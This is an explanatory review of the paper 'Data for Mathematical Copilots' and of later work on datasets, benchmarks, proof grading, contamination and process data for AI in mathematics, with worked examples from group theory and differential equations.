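# "Data for Mathematical Copilots": Simon Frieder and co-authors on how proofs should be presented to machine learning

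## The paper, its authors and its central claim

*Data for Mathematical Copilots* is about the data from which AI learns mathematics and the tests researchers use to measure how much it has learned. Simon Frieder, a computer scientist at Oxford, posted it on 19 December 2024 with 13 co-authors, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers. They claim that AI will not become a useful research partner for mathematicians if developers train and test it only on finished results, such as a theorem with its proof or a problem with its answer. They want data on how mathematicians reach those results, including the routine steps, the searches and the reasons for each idea. Their goal is a "mathematical copilot", a general system that helps with every part of research, from searching the literature to looking for counterexamples, and improves the user's own understanding.

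By late 2024, Google had reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics scored over 90% on MATH, a widely used collection of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. QwQ, a model that anyone could download, had matched that score. MATH's creators considered this the level of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Frieder and his co-authors accepted that MATH and the easier GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, indicate something about a model's reasoning, but called both "largely irrelevant to mathematical practice". Researchers rarely meet a question that somebody else has already posed cleanly and that has a known, short answer.

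Their urgency also came from history. Computer scientists had spent decades building programs to prove theorems or check proofs, hoping to help mathematicians, but most mathematicians never adopted them. Frieder and his co-authors attributed this to a lack of coordination between the two communities, and they feared it would happen again. They addressed the paper mainly to machine learning researchers, who were choosing the targets.

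### Models, benchmarks and proof assistants

These systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the values so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then usually train it further on smaller, selected collections ("fine-tuning"), or let it attempt tasks and reinforce what succeeds ("reinforcement learning"). The difference between imitating text and learning from success matters to the argument because a model that learns by imitation depends on what people have written down.

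A model learns from training data. Researchers hold back evaluation data to test how well it has learned. A benchmark is a fixed set of evaluation tasks, scored the same way for every model. It loses its value if its problems or solutions are in the training data, since the model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. To guard against suspicion of it, the makers of *FM-Pochi-32B*, an open model for writing proofs, say they trained every version before 09:00 Shanghai time on 15 July 2026, when that year's IMO began. Frieder and his co-authors knew of no contamination tests for QwQ's score on MATH.

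Most mathematics is informal, meaning ordinary prose mixed with symbols. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, one writes them as 2a and 2b, observes that they add up to 2(a + b), and stops. In formal mathematics the same argument becomes code. The writer has to specify what kind of numbers a and b are and what "even" means, and every step has to follow from a rule or an earlier theorem. Software called a proof assistant or interactive theorem prover, such as Lean or Isabelle, then checks the code. As Scientific American explained in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a proof assistant accepts only fully rigorous proofs, whereas a language model writing prose may well produce an argument that sounds logical but isn't.

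A computer can check a formal proof automatically, which is hard to do with an informal one. However, mathematicians talking at a blackboard exchange half-formed guesses and analogies that are easy to write down in prose but very hard to express in Lean.

### The authors

Frieder, who trained in both pure mathematics and computer science, came to the problem by testing ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and by January Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) had written *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, for which a team of mostly mathematicians graded ChatGPT's answers by hand on a new dataset, GHOSTS. In a retrospective a year later, also titled *Mathematical capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder wrote that the work had taken three weeks from first idea to submission, and that the model's ability was significantly below that of an average graduate student in mathematics.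 It often understood the question but failed to answer it correctly.

In *ChatGPT*, a 2023 article for his Oxford department, Frieder reported that the model worked best as a mathematical search engine, and that he had learned the name of the "vague topology" from it. So a model that was poor at proving theorems could already save a mathematician some time, which a score for correct proofs would not have measured. That experience makes the later paper's interest in everything around the proof easier to understand.

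Frieder has also spent much of his career on the kind of test he criticises. The Oxford Department of Computer Science page *Frieder Simon* lists among his publications a 2024 dataset of International Mathematical Olympiad problems for language models. In *Open-Source AI4Math*, a 2026 event notice, Frieder described himself as manager of the AI Math Olympiad, whose latest round drew more than 4,000 teams, and founder of the Fields Model Initiative, which he presented as part of open-source work on AI for mathematics. XTX Markets' *AIMO Prize Appoints Advisory Committee Members* (2024) lists Gowers and Terence Tao as advisers to the same competition. Both have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tao is not an author of the copilots paper, but he is thanked in its acknowledgements for useful remarks.

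A footnote to the first version lists each author's contribution. Frieder led the project, outlined its content and wrote the paper, with substantial help on particular parts. Jonas Bayer of Cambridge helped with everything on formal datasets. Katherine Collins, also of Cambridge, helped with the math datasheet, a questionnaire that the authors want dataset makers to fill in. Gowers and Jacob Loader contributed to the section on motivated proofs, which make clear where each step comes from. Julius Berner, András Juhász and Fabian Ruehle worked on the section about workflows, the sequences of small tasks that recur in research. Sean Welleck worked on the recommendations. Gowers's name has drawn attention to the paper, but the footnote lists him for only one section, so it would be a mistake to read the whole paper as his programme.

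### Narrow models, copilots and universal models

Frieder and colleagues sort AI systems for mathematics by how much they interact with people, with narrow models at one end. A fully narrow model works on one precisely defined kind of problem, requires specialist knowledge from its user, cannot explain itself and does not allow free conversation. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry, is close to fully narrow. It solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems, but the user has to master its formal input language. Other narrow models are statistical. Researchers have trained them on tables of raw mathematical data, for instance about knots, to find relationships that a human can then try to prove.

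Copilots are general systems that converse in natural language, read images, and are not limited to one area of mathematics. They can also use narrow models as tools. For example, a copilot could have a symbolic algebra program compute a derivative. Frieder and his co-authors regard language models as "early predecessors" of copilots. They point to Numina, which won the first AI Math Olympiad progress prize and turned mathematical questions into Python programs to do the calculation. They place most systems that existed in 2024 somewhere between narrow models and copilots.

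What they call universal models would go beyond both, generating theorems and theories on their own once pointed at a result. A user might name a conjecture and get a proof or a refutation, with comments on whether slightly different hypotheses would also work. In December 2024 the authors judged such systems "currently out of reach". That judgement dated quickly. By February 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models working with varying degrees of autonomy had solved over half of ten research-level questions in a one-week challenge called First Proof.

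The authors draw no hard lines between the three because automation and human involvement both come in degrees. This is sensible, but it makes their predictions harder to test. A model that proves a research-level lemma on request could count as an excellent copilot or a modest universal system, depending on how much the mathematician did before and after.

### From missing data to missing copilots

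Frieder and his co-authors argue that universal models depend on copilots, because one might build an "AI mathematician" by running a good general assistant in an automated loop. Copilots in turn depend on better data, because language models are the most promising candidates for the role and the datasets of 2024 supported only highly specialised systems. Existing datasets are result-based, pairing a question with its final answer or finished proof. The authors want process data, which records how somebody reached the result, including the choices and failed attempts. Textbooks and journal articles mostly omit this, so a model trained on all of them would still get little of it from them. Datasets of the intermediate stages "do not exist at all currently", they write, and they allow only GHOSTS as a preliminary exception, for literature search.

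The last of these steps is the most secure. Mathematics papers leave out the search that led to their proofs, and journals reward authors for short, polished proofs. The step from copilots to universal models is much weaker. Frieder and his co-authors say that it is "conceivable" to build autonomous systems out of copilots, and then treat autonomous systems as dependent on copilots. That does not follow, because there may be other routes. A program could try millions of formal proof steps, use a proof assistant to reject the invalid ones, and learn from the rest. It would need a supply of statements to prove and a great deal of computing power, but no record of how human mathematicians think.

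In their conclusion, Frieder and his co-authors leave open whether AI will need proofs annotated by people, since clever search through formal proofs might be enough. They add that the short history of machine learning "has taught us to expect the unexpected". They limit this doubt to the creation of proofs, and had already granted that result-based datasets are justified if proof search is all one wants. But they think mathematics is unlikely to shrink to proof search any time soon. For example, mathematicians also look for the right definitions, the ones that make a theory clear and easy to follow, and no proof assistant can certify that a definition is right in this sense. If formal search succeeds, it will refute the authors' claim that autonomous theorem provers have to wait for copilots, but not their claim that a research assistant needs abilities which proof search does not supply.

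The paper's request for data is also ambiguous, because "data" means both material to train on and material to test with, and one may be needed without the other. If a model picked up good research habits through reinforcement learning, without any special collection of workflows, the case for process data as training material would be much weaker. New benchmarks would still be justified, since a score on MATH could not measure whether the model had those habits.

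### The revision of December 2025

Between the two versions, Frieder put much of his public emphasis on testing. In *A Roadmap for Math Copilots*, a talk given in France in May, Frieder (2025) set out to show which benchmarks were missing and closed by calling for people to join a new one, BeyondProof. That summer, in *AIMO Remarks*, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Frieder (2025) reported that open models were rapidly closing the gap with proprietary ones where researchers agreed on the right benchmark tasks, but that both kinds of model had comparable limitations where they did not. This fits the idea that benchmarks direct progress. It fits equally well with the possibility that researchers settle first on the tasks that are easiest to define and score, and that models improve fastest on those anyway.

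The second version appeared under the same title on 19 December 2025, a year to the day after the first. Sam Looi and Cameron Freer joined the author list, bringing it to 16 names. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, also appears on the title page of the web edition but not in the preprint server's listing.

The first abstract called for a "paradigm shift" in dataset design and evaluation criteria. In the revised *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues ask for a "course correction". They also bring in Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In mathematics, this means that as developers aim for high benchmark scores, the scores become less reliable signs of mathematical ability. This can happen, for example, through contamination or through tuning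 a model on problems that closely resemble the test. The new abstract omits the datasheet, which was prominent in the old one, and includes a specific call for benchmarks that supervise the process of discovering a proof.

Goodhart's law strengthens the complaint about MATH and GSM8K, but it is also a problem for the proposed remedy. A benchmark for workflows or motivated proofs would become a target too, and developers could train models to produce text that looks like an account of discovery. The authors had already seen a form of this problem in the small experiment they ran for the paper's first version.

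That experiment is one of three kinds of evidence in the 2024 text. The largest is a review of about thirty existing datasets and the faults the authors found in them. Another is a set of worked examples, in which they break research workflows, mainly from differential equations and low-dimensional topology, into steps that could be recorded as data, and rewrite short proofs to show where each idea comes from. In the experiment, which they call preliminary, they asked two language models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2-90B, to write motivated proofs of five elementary results and to tell motivated proofs from unmotivated ones. They did not train a model on process data and compare it with one trained on finished proofs, which would be the most important test of their central claim.

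## What the review of existing datasets found

In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder and colleagues review 31 datasets and sort them by level:

| Level | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 7 | GSM8K (8,500 word problems), SVAMP (1,000) |
| Intermediate | 9 | MATH (12,500 competition problems), GAOKAO (844 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam) |
| College | 2 | TheoremQA (800 questions), ARB (234) |
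| Graduate to research | 3 | NaturalProofs (25,271 entries), GHOSTS (709), FrontierMath (full size unknown) |
| Olympiad | 4 | miniF2F (488 formal problems), IMO Small Challenge (100) |
| Mixed | 6 | AMPS (about 5.1 million, mostly computer-generated) |

Only three of the 31 datasets reach graduate or research level. The authors chose the list and call it non-exhaustive, so these proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. They also had a stake in the list, since Frieder is the first author of GHOSTS and of the IMO Small Challenge, and his co-author Sean Welleck is the first author of NaturalProofs. Two of the three most advanced datasets therefore come from the paper's own team, and the paper repeatedly names GHOSTS as the exception when it describes a fault. Still, outsiders can easily check most of the faults, since they concern what a dataset contains and how it scores answers.

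### Difficulty

The authors distinguish two kinds of difficulty. One is abstraction, the number of layers of definitions a reader needs to understand a question. A basic question about topological spaces may need one layer, while algebraic geometry needs several. The other is ingenuity, which the authors call proof sophistication. An olympiad problem, for example, is usually elementary to state but needs a very clever idea. Several 2024 datasets tested ingenuity, but very few went beyond undergraduate level in abstraction. The authors ask for datasets that progress in steps from existing levels to fields such as functional analysis, with its abstract arguments, and partial differential equations, with their intricate computations.

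This complaint became outdated sooner than the others. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) treats GSM8K and MATH as saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the benchmarks to distinguish well between them. In June 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) still named FrontierMath, which keeps its problems private, as hard enough for the latest models. Eight months later, models solved over half of the First Proof questions.

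QEDBench fills part of the gap. It has 272 proof problems in ten fields, from upper-undergraduate to early graduate level, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs that five models wrote for them. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 86.4% and GPT-5 Pro 76.8%. Pass rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues think the models struggled with combinatorics because they had to construct new objects instead of following a known method. Combinatorics usually needs few layers of definitions, so at this level the need for ingenuity seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the depth of definitions. The percentages for individual fields are rough because each field has only about 27 problems on average.

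### Scoring and question formats

Most of the datasets mark an answer only as right or wrong, so a developer learns how often a model fails but not whether it miscalculated, skipped a step or misread the question. GHOSTS is an attempt to record more. Its 709 prompts include textbook exercises, integrals, olympiad problems and proofs with missing pieces. Experts gave 1,636 ratings of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The dataset also labels answers with ten error codes, for faults such as a circular argument or an overlooked edge case, and five warning codes, for faults such as rambling or changing the notation.

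In one example from the ChatGPT study, Frieder and colleagues asked the model to prove that if two sets A and B are compact, then so is A + B, the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. (In the plane, "compact" means closed and bounded.) ChatGPT replied that the statement was false and offered a horizontal and a vertical line segment as a counterexample, but their sum is a filled square, which is compact. The answer received a 2, with codes for seriously wrong statements, a missing proof step and an unsupported inference.

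For about a fifth of the olympiad problems, the researchers told ChatGPT to work step by step or stated the task more explicitly. The average rating rose only slightly, but the codes showed that the model made fewer wrong statements and computational errors and more errors of logic.

Frieder and colleagues recommend labelling outputs with such codes and deriving the rating from them. Later researchers have more often used finer marks. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, introduced ProofBench, in which experts marked 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. They then had automatic graders pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The proofs picked by a simple right-or-wrong grader averaged 2.48 points, those picked by their ProofGrader averaged 4.14, and those picked by a human would have averaged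 4.62. ProofGrader also had marking schemes and combined several runs, so the gain did not come from the finer scale alone. A developer still can't tell from a mark of 4 what went wrong in the proof.

The datasets of 2024 also shared a format in which a textbook-like question is followed by one reply. Mathematicians ask other kinds of questions, and they ask follow-ups. They may want to know whether a proof constructs an object or only shows that it exists, whether someone has already proved a statement, or whether a draft has a gap. GHOSTS covers some of this, for instance by asking for an object's name from its description, but it allows no follow-up. The authors name CheckMate, a collection in which people solve problems with a model, as an exception. The proof datasets published since then mostly keep the old format, though they have made one neglected task, checking a proof, a research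 subject of its own.

### Automatic grading of proofs

No large dataset in 2024 let a computer check arbitrary proofs written in prose. Dataset makers instead asked for a number or formula and compared it with a stored answer. This method excludes problems that ask for a proof, and it can reward a bad argument that reaches the correct answer. Dekoninck and colleagues measured the second effect on 112 competition problems by having people check the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. When a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by only 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3.

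Frieder and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 were too weak at mathematics to grade another model's proofs. They advised dataset makers to annotate each problem in detail, so that a model could compare a proof with the annotations, and they asked for research on how well models grade. Researchers have since studied this a good deal.

The Open Proof Corpus gave the most encouraging result. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the IMO or reached the final stages of national selection, marked 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 88.1% accuracy.

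Ma and colleagues found that annotation made o3's marking much more accurate. Without any problem-specific material, o3's marks differed from the experts' by an average of 1.68 points out of 7. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the average difference fell to 0.96. This supports the 2024 recommendation, although here Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes. Experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality, so people may not have to do all the annotation by hand.

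At university level the graders did worse. In QEDBench, human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. One algebra proof assumed what it was meant to prove, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, and all seven model judges missed the circularity. GPT-5.2 Pro could have had an advantage because it drafted the grading rubrics, although experts revised them.

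In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues used a more controlled design in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted errors, mostly logical gaps and misapplied theorems, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. They then compared the grades given by 20 models with those of human experts. On their measure of agreement, 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best model without them scored 0.53.

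These results are compatible with the 88.1%, because giving a yes-or-no verdict on a competition proof is easier than finding a planted gap and deciding how many points to deduct for it. The test without reference material is more relevant to a mathematical copilot, since a new theorem has neither a model solution nor a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues improved several models' grading by having a model argue for each possible mark and then choosing among the arguments, but this method also needs a reference solution. Their models were from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro generation, so stronger ones may well have narrowed the gap.

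### Contamination

Once a dataset is public, its makers cannot stop it from ending up in training data. Developers of several models had looked for leaks by searching for matching runs of words. Frieder and colleagues point out that this may miss a problem reworded or written in different notation.

Their remedy is to publish one part of a dataset and hide another. If an open model scores much higher on the public part, it has probably seen those problems. The two parts must match in subject, difficulty and proof techniques, which takes work because each public problem needs a hidden partner that is similar but not just the same problem with new numbers. The method is also risky with models that run only on a company's servers, because testing them means sending the company the hidden problems.

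Two later studies made related comparisons and got different results. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues reworded every problem and used an AI search agent to look for solutions online. The agent found solutions for 88 problems and none for 126, and the researchers left out 58 unclear cases. The models averaged 0.826 on problems with online solutions and 0.809 on those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues compared three models' scores on competition problems from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. All three scored lower on the newer problems.

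Neither comparison is conclusive. Many QEDBench problems came from graduate textbooks, so a model may have trained on a solution that a web search does not find. Newer competition problems may be harder, or less like a model's training problems. A hidden split of matched problems would distinguish between these explanations better than either study.

### Goodhart's law and Yu Tsumura's 554th problem

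Goodhart's law applies even if none of a benchmark's problems leak. Developers who want higher scores on a test that checks only final answers can reinforce whatever produces correct answers, including lucky guesses and arguments with gaps. Scores will then rise faster than the ability to prove things, and o3's loss of almost 30% is what one would expect if that had happened.

In August 2025, shortly after AI systems had reached gold-medal scores on that year's IMO problems, Frieder and Hart (2025), in *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, presented a problem on which publicly available models failed. It concerns a group, a set of elements that one can multiply and invert, though the order of multiplication may matter. Two elements x and y generate the group and satisfy

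xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y.

The task is to prove that the group contains only the identity element, 1. One proof starts by rewriting the first equation as xy²x⁻¹ = y³. Putting an even power of y between x and x⁻¹ therefore multiplies its exponent by 3/2. Doing this three times to y⁸ gives y¹², y¹⁸ and y²⁷, so

x²y⁸x⁻² = y¹⁸ and x³y⁸x⁻³ = y²⁷.

The second equation is equivalent to x³ = yx²y⁻¹. Substituting this into x³y⁸x⁻³ gives y(x²y⁸x⁻²)y⁻¹, which is y¹⁸. Hence y²⁷ = y¹⁸, and so y⁹ = 1. Also, x²y⁴x⁻² = y⁹ = 1, so y⁴ = 1. Together these give y = 1, so the second equation becomes x² = x³, and x = 1.

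The proof is short and needs almost no group theory, but it depends on finding the right identities. A solution had been online since 2017, and 60 visitors to Tsumura's website reported solving the problem. Frieder and Hart gave 16 models one attempt each between 28 July and 3 August 2025, and told those with web access not to look for a solution. All 16 failed. For example, o3 assumed that xyx⁻¹ must be a power of y, but the first equation guarantees only that conjugating an even power of y by x gives a power of y. Frieder and Hart suspect that the search is so long that models make an algebraic mistake before they reach the right identities.

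One attempt per model is weak evidence about any single model, but the failure of all 16 is stronger evidence about the group. If each had had a 50% chance of success, all 16 would have failed about once in 65,000 trials. The test used only one problem, though, so it doesn't show how common such failures were. Frieder and Hart accept that repeated attempts might have produced a proof, that unreleased models might have solved the problem, and that a model with access to a symbolic theorem prover probably would have.

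They also expected developers to adapt their models to the problem once it became known, and predicted that other problems would then defeat the models. If developers do adapt their models this way, a later model's success on this problem would tell us little. The second prediction is hard to refute because there is always another problem to try. The failure does show that a model can get a problem wrong even when its solution is public, so we can't infer contamination just from finding a problem online.

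### Formal libraries

Proof assistants avoid the grading problem, but their libraries have other faults as data. Frieder and colleagues examine two such libraries, Lean's Mathlib and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs.

Isabelle has a tool called Sledgehammer, which passes a statement to several automatic theorem provers and returns a proof if one succeeds. People who write formal proofs therefore tend to break an argument into pieces that Sledgehammer can finish. If researchers cut the archive into single steps to make a dataset, many of the steps will suit the automation. A model can then score well by learning when to call the tool, with little grasp of the mathematics. The authors cite an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which models did much worse with common automation switched off, even on theorems that people had proved without it. They also suggest adding small test sets of proofs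 formalised without automation.

Formal libraries also contain near-duplicates. Mathlib has a lemma stating that a + b + (c + d) = a + c + (b + d) because it is convenient to have, although it follows easily from the usual rules for addition. Isabelle's archive is meant to preserve old work, and it contains at least five separate formalisations of category theory. If researchers split such a library at random, one version of a result may land in the training data and another in the test data, and a model may then pass by translating between them. The authors recommend testing on mathematics that nobody has formalised before.

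In *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved in this direction with 200 newly formalised theorems in mathematical analysis, which earlier formal benchmarks had covered thinly. They report that Seed-Prover had already solved all of miniF2F. On their own benchmark, GPT-5.5 proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral qualifying-exam theorems, within eight attempts each. Many failures came from models citing Mathlib results that do not exist, and the models did clearly better on the same problems in prose. So how well a model knows the tool can lower its formal score as well as raise it. The test had models write whole proofs of at most 32,000 tokens (word fragments), so its scores don't show what an agent could do by repeatedly revising a proof in response to Lean's errors.

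MA-ProofBench does not fully follow the 2024 recommendations. Its rules for a successful proof do not exclude automation, and its problems come mainly from widely used textbooks and public exams, so models may have seen prose solutions to them.

### The math datasheet

The authors want their math datasheet to make such faults visible. It adds questions to "datasheets for datasets", a general questionnaire about how a dataset was made and what it is for. Its main questions, answered here for MA-ProofBench, are these:

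| Question | MA-ProofBench |
|---|---|
| End results only, or intermediate stages too? | Theorem statements only; the model has to supply the proof |
| Focus? | Formal theorem proving in mathematical analysis |
| Are the proofs motivated, and who confirmed it? | Not applicable |
| Level of difficulty? | 100 undergraduate theorems, 100 at doctoral qualifying level |
| Who rated it, and on what scale? | Experts, on two levels, by number of key steps and abstraction |
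| Subject classification? | Six areas, including measure theory, complex analysis and functional analysis |
| Formal language and dependencies? | Lean 4, with Mathlib 4.28.0 for the evaluation |
| Who checked correctness, and how? | Three further experts translated each statement back into ordinary mathematics; two had to approve |

For datasets in prose, the datasheet also includes how detailed the proofs are and what language they are in. Dataset makers could provide most of this information with little effort, and it would save readers from searching a long paper.

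Researchers still use the general questionnaire without the mathematical additions, as Ospanov and colleagues did for their 2026 dataset. They reported no errors or noise to the best of their knowledge, although their two annotators had given exactly the same mark to only 58% of the solutions. The math datasheet includes questions about who checked the work and how, but not about how often the checkers agreed. None of its added questions cover contamination, near-duplicates or the use of automation in formal proofs, although Frieder and his co-authors identify all three as faults in their review.

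## Turning research work into data

Frieder and colleagues propose dividing mathematical research into small recurring tasks and recording the order in which mathematicians carry them out. Some of these workflows are global, such as searching the literature, and occur in every field. Others are local to one field or even one type of equation. A workflow of n steps becomes a list of n entries with ordinary text between them, and developers can fine-tune a model on many such lists.

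The initial training of language models already includes plenty of informal mathematics, from sources such as blogs and question-and-answer sites. Frieder and his co-authors accept this, but they think a model learns only weakly from such material because developers can hardly assess or control its quality. They work through examples of workflows rather than attempting a full catalogue, and some of these convert to data much more easily than others.

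### Looking up a sequence

Suppose a mathematician counts the solutions of a problem in its three smallest cases and gets 1, 4 and 44. An obvious next step is to look these numbers up in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a free database that lists known sequences with references to the literature. They appear in several places, such as in counting paths through certain lattices. They also come from multiplying together every other Lucas number, which gives 1, then 1 × 4 = 4, then 4 × 11 = 44. (The Lucas numbers are 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29 and so on, each the sum of the two before it.) The mathematician must then decide which match, if any, is relevant to the original problem. Counting a fourth case would help, since the next Lucas product is 1,276.

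The workflow has three steps: choose an object to look up, find work that describes it, and assess whether that work is relevant. Frieder and his co-authors hope that language models can extend it to objects that are much harder to look up than a list of integers. One example is an unusual topology on a space of functions, which someone else may have described in quite different words.

They suggest extracting examples automatically from published papers. If a proof cites an earlier result about an object, that citation is an example of a relevant match, and other papers about the same object are probably examples of irrelevant ones. This would take little effort, but the examples of irrelevant matches would be unreliable, because authors often overlook work that would have helped them. Published papers also don't list the objects that their authors looked up in vain, so the first step of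 the workflow would remain mostly unrecorded.

### A differential equation as a datapoint

The authors' main example from analysis concerns how fast the solution of a differential equation can grow. Take the equation u' = u cos u, where u' is the rate at which u changes over time. The usual technique is to choose an auxiliary quantity E, called a functional, that measures the size of the solution, and then to bound its growth. With E = u², the chain rule gives

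E' = 2uu' = 2u² cos u.

A cosine is never greater than 1, so E' ≤ 2u² = 2E. A standard result, Gronwall's lemma, turns an inequality of this form into a bound on E itself:

E(t) ≤ E(0)e^(2t).

Taking square roots shows that |u| grows no faster than e^t. In the five-part format that the authors propose, the equation, the functional, its derivative, the bound on the derivative and the Gronwall-type inequality become

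(u' = u cos u, E = u², E' = 2u² cos u, 2u² cos u ≤ 2u², E' ≤ 2E).

A symbolic algebra program can compute the third entry from the first two, so developers could generate many such lists automatically and vary the text around them. The authors also want "entry points", places where a user or a model can insert a different guess for E and have the tools run the remaining steps.

Guessing E is the hard part. With E = e^u, E' = E u cos u, and since u cos u has no upper limit, no constant C gives E' ≤ CE. The five-part list has no place for this failed attempt, although failed attempts are among the things Frieder and his co-authors find missing from textbooks. The list also doesn't show how sharp the resulting bound is. A solution that starts at u = 1 rises towards π/2, about 1.57, where the cosine is zero and growth stops, yet the bound allows it to reach 148 by time 5. A mathematician who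 looked at the equation for a minute would notice this and drop the energy method. One could add entries for discarded guesses and for the sharpness of the bound, but somebody who understands the problem would have to write many of them.

### Longer workflows

Workflows in low-dimensional topology, the study of shapes in up to four dimensions, vary widely in length. To prove that two knots are the same, a topologist draws both as diagrams and turns one into the other through a series of standard moves. This converts well to data, since each step is a diagram and software can check each move. But the choice of representation matters, because in ordinary diagrams one sometimes has to add crossings to a tangled loop before removing them all, which can trap a search that only ever simplifies. In grid diagrams, the number of crossings never has to rise, but the diagrams and moves are more complicated.

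To prove that two knots differ, it is not enough to try moves and fail. Topologists use an invariant, a number or algebraic object that comes out the same for every description of the same shape. If the invariants of two shapes differ, so do the shapes. Floer-theoretic invariants, which can distinguish shapes that simpler ones cannot, come from counting the solutions of certain differential equations in a space associated with the knot or manifold. (A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point.) Defining a new one takes eight steps:

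1. Associate a suitable space with the shape.
2. Decide which curves in that space to count.
3. Prove that the sets of solutions are well behaved.
4. Find a formula for their dimension.
5. Add the missing limit points to these sets.
6. Choose the coefficients and the algebraic structure.
7. Extract the invariant.
8. Prove that it doesn't depend on the choices made along the way.

Frieder and his co-authors warn that the data needed to cover all combinations of steps grows exponentially with the number of steps. Eight steps with three options each give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, though some may be impossible. This would be a serious obstacle if a model had to see every combination. A model that can combine steps it has learned separately might need far less data, since 24 single-step examples would show every option once. The shortage of experts is probably a bigger problem, because the third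 step alone can require difficult methods from partial differential equations.

### Collecting the steps

Some of this knowledge passes between mathematicians only in conversation. Frieder and his co-authors point to videos in which Gowers narrates his thoughts while solving competition problems, and they consider how to collect such material on a larger scale. Researchers could follow projects from beginning to end, but somebody would have to classify and record each task, and the mathematicians would lose working time. They recommend starting with transcribing lectures, seminars and panel discussions, which is easier because many recordings already exist. However, new discoveries can take a long time to reach lectures. Conversations at conferences are more up to date, but participants would have to agree to be recorded, and they admit that this would require a large change in attitudes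 even with privacy protections.

Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdMath*, found a source that avoids part of this cost. Since 2016, school and undergraduate students in one programme have worked on unsolved problems in a public online forum, modelled on the Polymath projects, Gowers and Tao's experiments in mass collaboration. The researchers extracted 164 chains of posts, each leading from an open problem to a proved result, and paid experts to label what each post contributed. Of these chains, 88 led to results in 12 papers. The forum's operator replaced usernames with codes and removed exact times, and the researchers then searched the posts for remaining names. They acknowledge that someone could still identify participants, because the original discussions are public.

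CrowdMath is process data of the kind that Frieder and colleagues said did not exist in 2024, but it records only part of the process. Of its 164 chains, 81 consist of a single post. Muckatira and her co-authors built every chain around a completed result, so they left out abandoned ideas and computations that led nowhere. The participants' habits may also differ from those of professional researchers.

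The researchers tested six models on the dataset. When the models had to pick the next post in a discussion from four options, they were right 83% to 88% of the time. The wrong options came from other discussions, though, and choosing the post with the most similar vocabulary was right 56% of the time. The models did much worse at deciding whether a post contained a result, partial progress, an error or the discovery of an error. The best accuracy was 39%, while always answering "result" would have given 60%. This is partly because the models and the dataset defined "result" differently. In 30% of the cases where a model labeled a result as partial progress, the reason it gave was that the post did not fully solve the original problem, whereas the dataset counts any self-contained new finding as a result. A copilot would still need to judge such contributions correctly, but the test probably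 exaggerates how badly the models understood the mathematics.

BeyondProof, the benchmark for which Frieder sought participants in his talk of May 2025, does not seem to have appeared under that name.

### Two results from 2026

In 2024 Frieder and colleagues thought it "unlikely" that fully automated mathematical systems would exist without the proper datasets. Less than two years later, OpenAI had a system that matched much of their description. On 6 October 2026, the company published 372 results on open problems from an unreleased internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

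*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published on 26 October, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, proposed by Christopher Sogge in 1991. The conjecture implies that waves can focus very strongly only for brief periods, so at a typical moment they focus much less than in the worst case. The proof holds in every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures of analysis, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October and that the company had a Lean version the next day. The key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. The simpler workflow for u' = u cos u also depends on finding the right auxiliary object, and the five-part datapoint gives a model the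 least help with that step.

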